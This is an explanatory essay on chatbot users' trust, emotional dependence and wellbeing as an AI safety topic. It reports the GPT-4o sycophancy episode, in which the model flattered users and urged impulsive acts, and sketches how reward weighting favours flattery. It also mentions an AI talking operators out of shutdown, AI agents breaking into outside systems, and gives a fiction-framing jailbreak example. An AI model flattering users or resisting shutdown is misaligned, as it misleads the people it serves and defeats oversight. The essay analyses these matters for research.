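# Trust, dependence and wellbeing of chatbot users as a concern of AI safety

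## Who relies on chatbots, and what trust and dependence mean

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is a statistical system. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train it again to produce replies judged to be good. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, probably has the most users. People use it to tidy up emails and find recipes, but they also ask it whether they should see a doctor about a lump or whether they should leave their husband. Research on users' trust, dependence and wellbeing is mostly about these medical and personal questions and what happens to the people who ask them.

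Jailbreaks and benchmarks are more familiar topics in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, than users' trust, dependence and wellbeing. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone who cannot get a chatbot to explain how to forge a doctor's note might ask for a short story in which a character forges one, step by step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. Even if a model resisted every known jailbreak and scored highest on every benchmark, a person with no wish to misuse it could still act on a wrong answer about her medication.

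### How many people, and what they ask about

OpenAI says it has more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and over 100 million paying customers. It gave both numbers at a press briefing that Bloomberg reported on 2 December 2026, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article's table of earlier announcements starts at 100 million weekly users in November 2023.

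These figures count accounts rather than people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and two American universities, explains that OpenAI counts login credentials, plus browser cookies for people who do not log in, so someone with two email addresses can be counted twice. Rival companies' totals are little help in estimating the size of the whole market. Google reports a billion users of its Gemini app and Meta over a billion of its assistant, but both count monthly users, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes, and many people presumably use more than one of the three.

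OpenAI gives its clearest count of people for health. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. The July post announced a feature that connects medical records to the chatbot. People ask about lab results and prepare for appointments. They also ask about insurance, and The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* puts those questions at nearly two million a week. Both figures come from OpenAI, which has a product to sell, and no outsider has audited them.

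In *JAMA Network Open* on 30 November 2026, Alex Russell, Jon-Patrick Allem and their colleagues reported an independent survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. It found that 34% had at some time used a chatbot for mental health support and 27% had done so in the past month, according to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026). PhillyVoice (2026) puts daily use at 3.6%. Those who had used a chatbot this way in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. A single survey cannot show which came first, and low mood may well lead people to chatbots more often than chatbots lower people's mood. The recent users were also more likely to have sought advice from friends and family, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest claim that chatbots replace people, but they were no more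 likely to have seen a professional.

About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern trouble with other people, according to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). The article relays a *New York Times* report by Kashmir Hill, published on 29 November 2026, about an internal OpenAI document that an employee had given her.

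Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported a lower figure in April 2026, with about 6% of conversations seeking personal guidance. Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* explains that this percentage is of the chats left after researchers filtered an initial sample of one million. Of the conversations seeking guidance, 27% were about health and wellbeing, 26% about work, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance, according to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos*. Claude's users lean towards programming, which may be enough to explain the smaller share of advice.

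Legal use is the hardest to count because OpenAI's 2025 classification has no category for it, so a question about an eviction notice could fall under several headings. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that the company checks its models for factual errors on financial, medical and legal queries, so it does expect legal questions.

### Why the estimates differ

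A small share of messages can come from a large share of users. Just over 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health, according to The Decoder. TechTarget's *Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?* reports that about a quarter of the chatbot's regular users, then some 800 million, asked a health question in a given week. These figures are consistent because each user sends many messages. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. If 5% of those messages were about health and a quarter of users wrote them, each of those users sent about five health messages a week, the equivalent of one short exchange.

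Sources also differ on what these figures count. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) gives the 300 million as questions, while OpenAI's announcement gives it as people. The Decoder reports that 40 million Americans consult ChatGPT on medical matters daily. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) gives the figure as more than 40 million people, without specifying a country, although OpenAI gave Axios the underlying report.

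The gap between OpenAI's own figures is more puzzling. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and had a language model sort the messages into 24 categories without any human reading them. The model put 1.9% under "Relationships and Personal Reflection". Nearly half of the later 15% is around 7%, more than three times that share.

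Part of the answer is probably how the categories were defined. "Life advice" sounds broad and may include much that the 2025 paper classified elsewhere. That paper counted how-to advice separately, at 8.5% of messages, and had another category for health and self-care. A request to soften a text to an ex-boyfriend could have counted as writing. The difference between counting messages and counting conversations matters less than it may seem, because the 2025 paper sampled one message from each conversation, so long chats did not outweigh short ones. It still matters somewhat, because if a chat moves from a recipe to a divorce, the sampled message may be about the recipe.

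The 2025 sample also left out users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, anyone who had opted out of sharing chats for training, and all deleted conversations. People are probably more likely to delete a chat about their marriage than one about a spreadsheet. Habits were also changing, with messages unrelated to work rising from 53% to 73% of the total in the year to June 2025, and the internal figure became public well over a year after that. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much each of these factors contributes, because the company has not published the document. The number of distinct users behind the 15% is also unknown. Only the 1.9% has a published method, but even that smaller share came to some 340 million messages a week at July 2025 volumes.

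Surveys have their own problems, because people misremember or misreport what they do, and different surveys sample different groups. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, put the share at 19.2% among 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is well below the 34% in *JAMA Network Open*, but RAND's sample included twelve-year-olds, and RAND found use more common from 18 upwards. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports a third survey, in which nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI turn to it for emotional support or similar help. The share of all adults must be lower.

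### Trust, reliance and dependence

None of these counts measures trust, which psychologists commonly define as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. For a chatbot, this means a user's willingness to act on its output when an error would harm them. A traveller trusts ChatGPT if she would book a non-refundable flight based on its answer that she needs no visa. Asking it for a limerick requires no trust, because a bad limerick does no harm.

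Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as booking the flight a chatbot suggests. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological literature, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) show that people's attitudes often don't match their behaviour. Some people report trusting an AI system but never use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes look high. In one cross-cultural experiment, still a preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they shifted their own judgements about as far on the advice of either. Similarly, a tenant with a hearing the next day and no money for a solicitor might send a letter written by a chatbot even though he thinks it may well be wrong.

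Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, or deferring to a system more than its accuracy warrants. A forager who eats a mushroom because a chatbot identified it from a photograph over-relies on the chatbot even if the mushroom turns out to be harmless. Overreliance is harder to measure than to define, and the experiments on medical advice show how researchers try. The remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. A student with calibrated trust lets the chatbot fix her commas unchecked but looks up every reference it supplies. Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better. By this definition it isn't, since users can miss good advice by trusting too little or accept bad advice by trusting too much.

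Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable or that displaces other people. It has little to do with the chatbot's accuracy. A nurse who complains to ChatGPT after a bad shift and then goes to dinner with her sister is only relying on it for comfort. If she can't settle on a night when the service is down, or has stopped calling her sister, she may be becoming dependent. People can also trust a chatbot without depending on it emotionally. A retired engineer may trust one entirely on unit conversions, but use it only twice a year and not miss it if it were gone.

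Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going and how it feels to them. Studies measure it with scales of mood, loneliness, functioning or satisfaction, for example by asking how often someone felt left out in the past week. The choice of scale matters because one aspect of wellbeing can improve while another worsens. A widower might feel more cheerful after each evening's chat with a chatbot but see less of his friends over a winter.

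Some philosophers object to saying that people trust AI. They argue that genuine trust is a response to another's good will or sense of obligation, and a machine has neither, so people can only rely on AI as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, people may still treat AI as something to trust, and the evidence suggests that they do. In another preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". The objection does not affect the definition of trust used here, which concerns only the user's willingness to act.

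### Why the replies invite trust

Trust is a judgment that the user makes, so a developer can make a system more reliable but cannot directly make people trust it. People judge the competence and character of strangers from very little information, often automatically, and irrelevant traits such as good looks influence them. They judge machines in a similar way. Psychologists working in the "computers as social actors" framework have found that people apply social rules and expectations to computers and perceive personalities in them.

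Fluency is probably one of these cues. A person who answers a medical question quickly and clearly usually knows some medicine. A language model writes clear sentences whether or not they are correct, so fluency is a much less reliable sign of knowledge, but people still habitually rely on it. Consistent with this, a meta-analysis that Everett and colleagues cite found that performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI it covered, but mattered relatively less for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. Impressions of honesty and good intentions also affect trust, and a warm reply can create them even when it is wrong.

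Personalized answers can also build trust. Chatterji and colleagues contrast looking up the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, which are the same for everyone, with asking for a training plan suited to the user's fitness and goals. The plan feels more like the work of a coach who has listened, but it is harder to check because no one else has published the same plan. Chatbots that agree with users can gain more trust too. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people rated sycophantic AI tools, those that flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy, as more intelligent and more moral. Training can produce this tendency. RAND's researchers reported that 92% of young people who used chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful, but cautioned that the figure may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice.

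Availability explains reliance better than it explains trust. The young adults in the *JAMA Network Open* survey gave constant availability as their main reason for using chatbots for support, followed by feeling less judged than they would with people. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. At those hours, the alternative is seldom a doctor. Privacy makes asking easier, but it also means that people who might have questioned the answer don't hear it. In RAND's survey, 63% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one.

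Reported trust in AI varies by country and by type of system. A systematic review described by Everett and colleagues put average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, at about 47 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia, though people in different countries may also use such scales differently. In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half said they were willing to trust AI. Respondents trusted AI built for healthcare more than generative AI, the category that includes ChatGPT. Many people still ask ChatGPT about their health, and it is free and available all night.

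## Has AI safety research turned from jailbreaks to users?

People who connect chatbot use with AI safety often confuse the claim that safety researchers should pay more attention to what happens to users with the claim that they have already begun to. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, a researcher might think that lonely chatbot users are a matter for psychologists and still notice that her colleagues have started publishing about them. The first claim needs an argument about harms and priorities, while the second needs evidence of what researchers study.

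Early work on AI safety had little to do with ordinary users. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), the people who took up the subject in the mid-2000s worried about hypothetical machines at least as intelligent as humans, and about how to keep control of them. Dario Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused on accidents in machine learning systems, such as unintended side effects. Others have since used "AI safety" to cover almost any harm from AI, including criminal misuse. Jailbreak research mostly deals with misuse, so it treats the user as an adversary.

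### The argument for studying users

The case for a shift has four steps:

1. A vast number of people use chatbots, many of them for personal matters.
2. A series of replies can harm a person even though each reply passes every filter.
3. Most safety tests score single replies.
4. So nobody can establish that a chatbot is safe without taking measurements on the people who use it.

The amount of personal use is less certain than the number of users. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites two surveys by Marc Zao-Sanders in which therapy and companionship rose from the second most common use of generative AI in 2024 to the most common in 2025. Zao-Sanders relied mainly on anonymous Reddit posts, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a personal crisis than about one that did a routine task. OpenAI's sample of actual messages suggested that therapy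 and companionship were much less common.

The large number of users also proves little by itself. If one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users came to serious harm in a given week, that would be 120,000 people. Even a rare benefit would also reach many people, and nobody knows the rate of either harm or benefit. With so many users, it would be worth spending a good deal of money to find out.

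A filter that checks each chatbot reply for forbidden content can miss harm that builds up over many replies. Suppose a man complains to a chatbot about his brother every evening for three months, and it always replies with sympathy. The filter would find nothing wrong with any of the ninety replies, each of which a kind friend could have written, but by the end the man is no longer speaking to his brother. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) call this multi-turn harm in *Affective AI Safety*. They argue that it comes from gradual exposure, so a tester who looks at one output at a time may have nothing to flag.

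Their real examples are less clear-cut. In one, a recommendation algorithm, which chooses what a user sees next, showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide. The accumulation surely mattered, but a filter could have removed many of those items individually. They also cite an analysis of 391,000 messages from users who had suffered bad outcomes, in which chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. Because the analysis covered only people who came to harm, it can't show whether the flattery contributed, since unharmed users may have received just as much. Still, the premise is only that this kind of harm can happen, which is easy to believe. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

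The evidence that most tests score single replies is partly indirect. A review of 144 open safety datasets by Röttger and colleagues, cited by Ifländer and colleagues, found that the vast majority dealt with dangerous, toxic, biased or privacy-violating content and that few covered emotional harm. This finding concerns the subjects of the tests rather than their length. The training process offers more direct support. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate individual replies and developers adjust the model towards the ones raters prefer. Raters tend to reward warmth and agreement, but they cannot judge the effect of ninety warm replies in a row. Some developers have since begun to test long conversations about mental health, so the claim that most tests score single replies is probably less true now than in 2024.

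Even if all this is right, the conclusion doesn't immediately follow, because testers could have a second language model play the user through a long conversation and score the exchange. This puts nobody at risk and allows a fair comparison between chatbots. But a simulated user can't become lonelier over several months, so researchers would have to check the results against studies of real people. Those studies need not expose anyone to anything new. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, for example, paid a random group of Facebook users to stop using the site and compared their wellbeing with that of people who kept using it.

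People may not notice what is happening to them, so Ifländer and colleagues warn against relying only on what users report at the time. The man in the example might sincerely say that the chatbot has been a great help with his brother. Researchers would do better to count how often he sees his family, or to ask the brother.

### Affective safety and its three kinds of harm

"Affective" means related to emotions and moods. Ifländer and colleagues use "affective safety" for the risks that would not exist, or would be fundamentally different, if humans were not emotional beings. They define a system as unsafe if it works with people's emotional states, for instance by inferring them, or influences those states, and causes harm in doing so even under normal use. They define harm as any effect on a person's emotional life that worsens her psychological wellbeing, undermines her emotional autonomy,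 or impairs her ability to manage her feelings or act as herself, even if she doesn't recognise it as harm.

Ifländer and colleagues divide these harms into three types. In the first, affective self-alienation, a person's emotional responses gradually separate from her own sense of what matters. Suppose a woman who used to shrug off small slights at work starts describing them to a chatbot that treats each one as an outrage. A year later the slights enrage her, and the anger feels entirely her own. Ifländer and colleagues think such a change tends to be hard for the person to detect, because emotions direct attention. She may no longer notice what she has stopped caring about.

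Fairness and bias harms arise when a system interprets the emotions of some groups differently from those of others. In studies that Ifländer and colleagues cite, models tended to attribute passive emotions such as sadness to women and more aggressive ones to men in identical situations. A chatbot with this bias might console a woman who is furious with her landlord but help a man in the same position write a complaint.

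Relational harms are damage to the ties between people. Someone who gets used to a companion that never sulks or disagrees may lose patience with a husband who does both. The husband is then harmed too, although he has never used the chatbot.

Evidence for bias is the easiest to collect, because researchers can change only the sex of a person in a scenario and compare the answers. To study relational harm, they have to follow people for months. Self-alienation is harder still to study, because friendships, novels and therapy also change how people feel about things, often for the better. The definition includes harm that the person doesn't recognise, so her contentment would not count against a finding of self-alienation. Researchers would need an independent way to tell distortion from growth, and nobody has one. Ifländer and colleagues say that the necessary benchmarks and metrics are missing,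 and call for measures of dependency and lost autonomy.

Their definition also sets no minimum severity. A chatbot that puts someone in a bad mood for ten minutes has slightly set back that person's wellbeing, and some safety engineers would question whether such small effects belong under "safety".

### Whether the word "safety" is being stretched

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the way words about harm gradually widen in meaning. In the 1970s, for instance, "bullying" meant intentional and repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act, and new settings, such as offices and the internet. Haslam calls the first change vertical creep and the second horizontal creep.

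Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has also broadened. In safety engineering, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers have usually taken harm to health to mean death, injury or severe psychological damage. Fearnley and Habli argue that AI safety now extends to less severe harms, such as effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, and to other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction.

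They don't say whether this is good overall. Developers may consider more of the ways a system can hurt people, and they have to say explicitly which ones they have dealt with. But if everything is a safety issue, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do first. A company might also find it easier to pass off a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the term had grown to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", though he had in mind human rights and the UN's development goals, not users' mental health.

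How much the meaning of "safety" has widened depends on the starting point. If the term comes from engineering, human extinction and loneliness are both later additions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* starts instead with the researchers of the mid-2000s, whose original subject was superintelligence, and treats users' moods as a later addition. The word's original meaning therefore can't settle what it should cover now. The gravest harms to users, such as suicide, count even under a narrow definition because they are deaths.

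A more practical reply comes from *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft that Fearnley and Habli had circulated in January 2025 with eight colleagues at the University of York. It proposes to include psychological harm in AI safety but to leave out systemic injustice. It counts frustration and sadness as harms, along with mental illness, but does not treat every system that causes them as unsafe. Safety engineers judge risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it is, and then ask whether the result is acceptable. Kitchen knives are still sold even though they cause many small cuts, and a chatbot that occasionally annoys people can similarly be safe.

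The York group also point to precedent. Safety engineers already study how crowded cockpit displays tire and distract pilots, mainly because a distracted pilot may crash. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which Parliament passed with social media in mind, defines harm as "physical or psychological".

To show that engineers could assess psychological risk, Fearnley and colleagues draw a "bow-tie" diagram, a standard tool in the field. The unwanted event, here a toxic reply from a chatbot, goes in the middle. Its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left, and its consequences go on the right. Measures that might prevent the event go between it and the causes. The diagram works well enough for a toxic reply, which is a single bad output of the kind that filters already look for, but there is no such event to put in the middle when a man drifts away from his brother.

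The York group leaves out systemic harms because it says they are indirect, slow and influenced by outside factors, so testers cannot identify them from a model's outputs. Much of that is also true of emotional dependence. The group has a good case for counting psychological harm, but it has yet to show how engineers would assess harm that develops gradually.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take a broader view. They think AI safety includes any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and that people should judge each effort on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between them. On this view, the disagreement is about priorities rather than the definition of AI safety. The definition still has practical effects, however, because the boundaries of a field influence who gets funding and whom governments consult, as Fearnley and Habli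 point out.

### The case for concentrating on catastrophe

Someone could accept everything so far and still think safety researchers shouldn't study users. Even a small chance that advanced AI will kill a large part of humanity might deserve most of the field's effort, because almost no amount of loneliness or bad advice would be as bad. Doctors, psychologists and consumer regulators already look after people's wellbeing, while few people outside AI safety know how to keep a powerful system under control. On this view, a safety researcher who switches to studying users leaves a gap that nobody else will fill.

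Chalkidis and Søgaard describe choosing which risks to address as triage, and they think the type and volume of use should be a major consideration. This favours harms that are common now. Their opponents would multiply the severity of each harm by its probability, which favours catastrophe unless its probability is tiny. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which can't be estimated from studies of chatbot users. Not everyone in the field accepts that existential risk is the neglected subject, either. Fearnley and Habli quote a complaint by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh that existential risk may have overshadowed decades of engineering work on making AI systems robust and reliable.

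The objection also depends on the assumption that the two kinds of work compete for the same resources, which is only partly true. A clinical psychologist who runs a trial with lonely users would not otherwise be working on how to control a superintelligence. But a developer's testing budget is limited, as is the time in the last few weeks before a model's release, so testing for emotional dependence may well leave less time to test for dangerous capabilities.

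Some work serves both purposes. A system that can talk a vulnerable user into a false belief might also talk its operators out of switching it off, and outside researchers need access to long conversations to study either. But a trial of whether students forget how to write essays would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The objection is a good reason not to reassign people who work on controlling advanced AI, but a much weaker argument against bringing in people with other skills to study users.

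### Ten papers in eighteen thousand

*Brainrot* provides the most useful evidence on whether attention has already shifted, in a survey covering 2022 to 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, searched technical reports, system cards and similar documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They looked for keywords, then read the passages to check that each word had the relevant sense. Their standard was generous, since a developer only had to discuss a risk, test for it or state an intention to reduce it. Developers had written about discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and in the last two years had paid more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They had written much less about mental health, deskilling or addiction.

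Chalkidis and Søgaard then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, and at the main computational linguistics conferences. The number of AI safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. Of the roughly 18,000 papers on all subjects in 2025, only 10 dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health. They found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction, one of them a 2023 paper about suggesting breaks to users.

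The result depends on the search terms. For mental health, the published list has "mental", "psychological", "emotional" and "well-being". For addiction it has "addiction", "addictive", "over-reliance", "dopamine" and "dependence", and for deskilling "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". It does not include sycophancy, loneliness, companionship, attachment or trust, although Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss all of these in connection with addiction or over-reliance. The search could easily have missed an experiment on whether flattery makes people more stubborn. It could also have missed papers that spell "wellbeing" or "overreliance" without the hyphen, unless it allowed for both spellings.

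Other words on the list would also match irrelevant papers. "Representation" is meant to catch papers on fairness, but in machine learning it usually means the way a model encodes data. "Chemical" is meant to catch papers on weapons but would also match papers on drug design. Chalkidis and Søgaard could not check thousands of papers by hand, so for the conferences they switched to more specific terms, such as "child abuse" instead of "child". They give only a few examples of these terms, so nobody else can repeat the search exactly, and they say they care more about the general trend than the precise numbers. The trend is probably right, because even if they had missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true total would be 100, which is still under 0.6% of the year's papers.

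The choice of conferences matters more, because much of the research that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite on deskilling and addiction was published elsewhere. A survey of critical thinking among office workers appeared at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Studies of addiction appeared in journals of marketing and of technology and society, and a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies in a gastroenterology journal. A search restricted to abstracts also misses papers that measure effects on users but mention them only in the main text.

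They also searched FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes research on people, and found that papers on misinformation and factual errors outnumbered the rest there too. Yet two of the studies they cite on psychological risks appeared at FAccT in 2025. So the figure of ten is good evidence that machine learning researchers rarely write about users' mental health at their own conferences, but poor evidence that nobody studies it. The conference figure is still more worrying for AI safety, since many of the people who build and train chatbots publish at these conferences and may never read a marketing journal.

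Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect:

- Companies deal first with harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination.
- Accurate and inoffensive replies help to sell a chatbot, while telling people to log off reduces traffic.
- Some harms are easier to identify than others. Anyone can point to a slur in a reply, but dependence only becomes visible across many conversations.
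- Researchers need publications, so they prefer problems on which they can expect quick progress.
- Academics follow the industry, which has the computing power and hires away much of the talent.

They tested none of these explanations and say that the list rests heavily on their own perception. The legal explanation can at least be tested. If it is right, developers should begin to write more about dependence in their documents now that some governments have passed rules on companion chatbots. The third and fourth explanations are hard to separate, because a harm that is easy to identify is also easy to turn into a dataset and a publication.

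They might have added that the evidence of harm was weak. By their own account, most studies of deskilling and addiction are one-off surveys that rely on self-reports, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. A cautious researcher reading those studies in 2025 might have decided to wait.

### Evidence of a change since 2025

The survey stops at the end of 2025, so it is best treated as a baseline. Later evidence is patchier, but it suggests that the field has widened a little. The complaints in *Brainrot* and *Affective AI Safety*, both from 2026, are themselves part of that change.

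The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts, gives some idea of what governments hear about. Ifländer and colleagues say that the 2025 edition concentrated on misuse, misinformation and model capabilities, and treated emotional harms as peripheral. The 2026 edition treats risks to human autonomy as a topic in its own right. The emphasis has changed, but because the report summarises other people's research, the new topic doesn't mean that more people are studying those risks.

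The British government's record is mixed. When it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it named psychological impacts and manipulation among the properties relevant to safety, as Fearnley and Habli note. The institute's remit therefore included users two years before the conference papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard counted. The government has since renamed it the AI Security Institute, which suggests more emphasis on attacks and misuse, although the name is weak evidence of how its staff spend their time.

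Some interest now comes from inside the industry. Researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints and worries about AI (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, *Move Fast and Mend Things*, 2026). They kept 575,000 posts and sorted them into 12 categories of harm. Concerns that grew over the period included grief at the loss of an AI companion and privacy breaches by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

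The totals call for some caution. Of the 50 model-selected posts that Rowe and colleagues checked, 15 were not about AI harms, and they relied on a later stage of sorting to remove such errors. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and better educated than the general population. Even so, a chatbot company is paying people to find out what users complain about and to look for harms that an expert list might leave out.

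None of this shows a turn away from jailbreaks. Safety research has grown so quickly that work on users could increase several times over without any other subject shrinking. Developers wrote more about cyberattacks and weapons at the end of the period Chalkidis and Søgaard studied than at the beginning. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, which has given safety researchers an urgent reason to work on controlling AI systems.

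## How GPT-4o came to flatter its users, and what flattery does

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, the longest run of any model since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI updated it several times in its first year, mainly to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. The update it began releasing on 24 April 2025 made the model flatter people. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It might, for example, have encouraged someone drafting a furious resignation letter at midnight to send it.

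OpenAI completed the release on Friday and watched users' reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a great many people must have talked to the flattering version in those few days.

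### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter one, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to the longer post of 2 May, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past chats, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes, in what it calls an early assessment, that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither post gives any measurements, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new reward contributed.

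OpenAI also explained in its 2 May post why nobody stopped the release. The results on its standard sets of test questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new and old versions, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers there were already studying emotional reliance.

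Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results instead. The A/B test was unlikely to show whether the testers were right, because people who enjoy flattery will say they like the model.

The update also went against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. His worry connects flattery with a much older concern in AI safety, that training may produce something developers did not intend.

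OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use would become a larger part of its safety work.

### How training on preferences rewards agreement

Training can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wants one. Developers commonly begin by showing people two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that fits those choices. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which can also rank chess players from their wins and losses. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of replies A and B, then

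P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. When the two rewards are equal, a person has a 50% chance of preferring A. The chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3.

The formula doesn't include people's reasons for preferring a reply. Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that says she was. To fit their choices, the reward model will score that reply about 0.4 higher than the alternative, whether the raters thought it was wiser or merely kinder.

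In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. OpenAI says that it combines reward signals from several sources and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. An invented example shows how much can depend on the weights. An honest reply scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. Let the total reward be quality plus w times approval:

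- The honest reply gets 1.0 + 0.2w.
- The flattering reply gets 0.7 + 0.9w.

The totals are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, which makes w about 0.43. Raising the weight above that switches the higher-scoring reply from the honest one to the flattering one, even though the flattering reply is still lower in quality and neither reply has changed.

Training can also turn a small difference in reward into a strong tendency to flatter. Developers usually include a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In the standard mathematical treatment, the ideal result of training multiplies the original odds of one reply against another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out giving the two replies equally often, the trained model would flatter about 29% of the time with w at 0.3 and about 77% of the time with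 w at 0.6. The difference in reward at 0.6 is only 0.12, which in the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to raters preferring the flattering reply 53% of the time.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also reward approval, although the user rates one reply instead of comparing two. OpenAI has not said what weights it used, so the example shows only that the mechanism is possible. The mechanism fits the company's explanation well, since adding a reward for approval and weakening the main signal would both raise w.

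Developers would lose useful information if they ignored users' approval altogether. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong with the reply. But users can rate a reply long before they learn its effects. The woman who skipped the wedding can press the button within seconds of reading that she did nothing wrong, but it may be months before she finds out how her sister feels.

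### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common "social sycophancy" is and how it affects people. Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image, as opposed to agreeing with a factual mistake. If a man says he thinks he did something wrong and a chatbot replies that he did what was right for him, the chatbot is flattering him even though it contradicts him.

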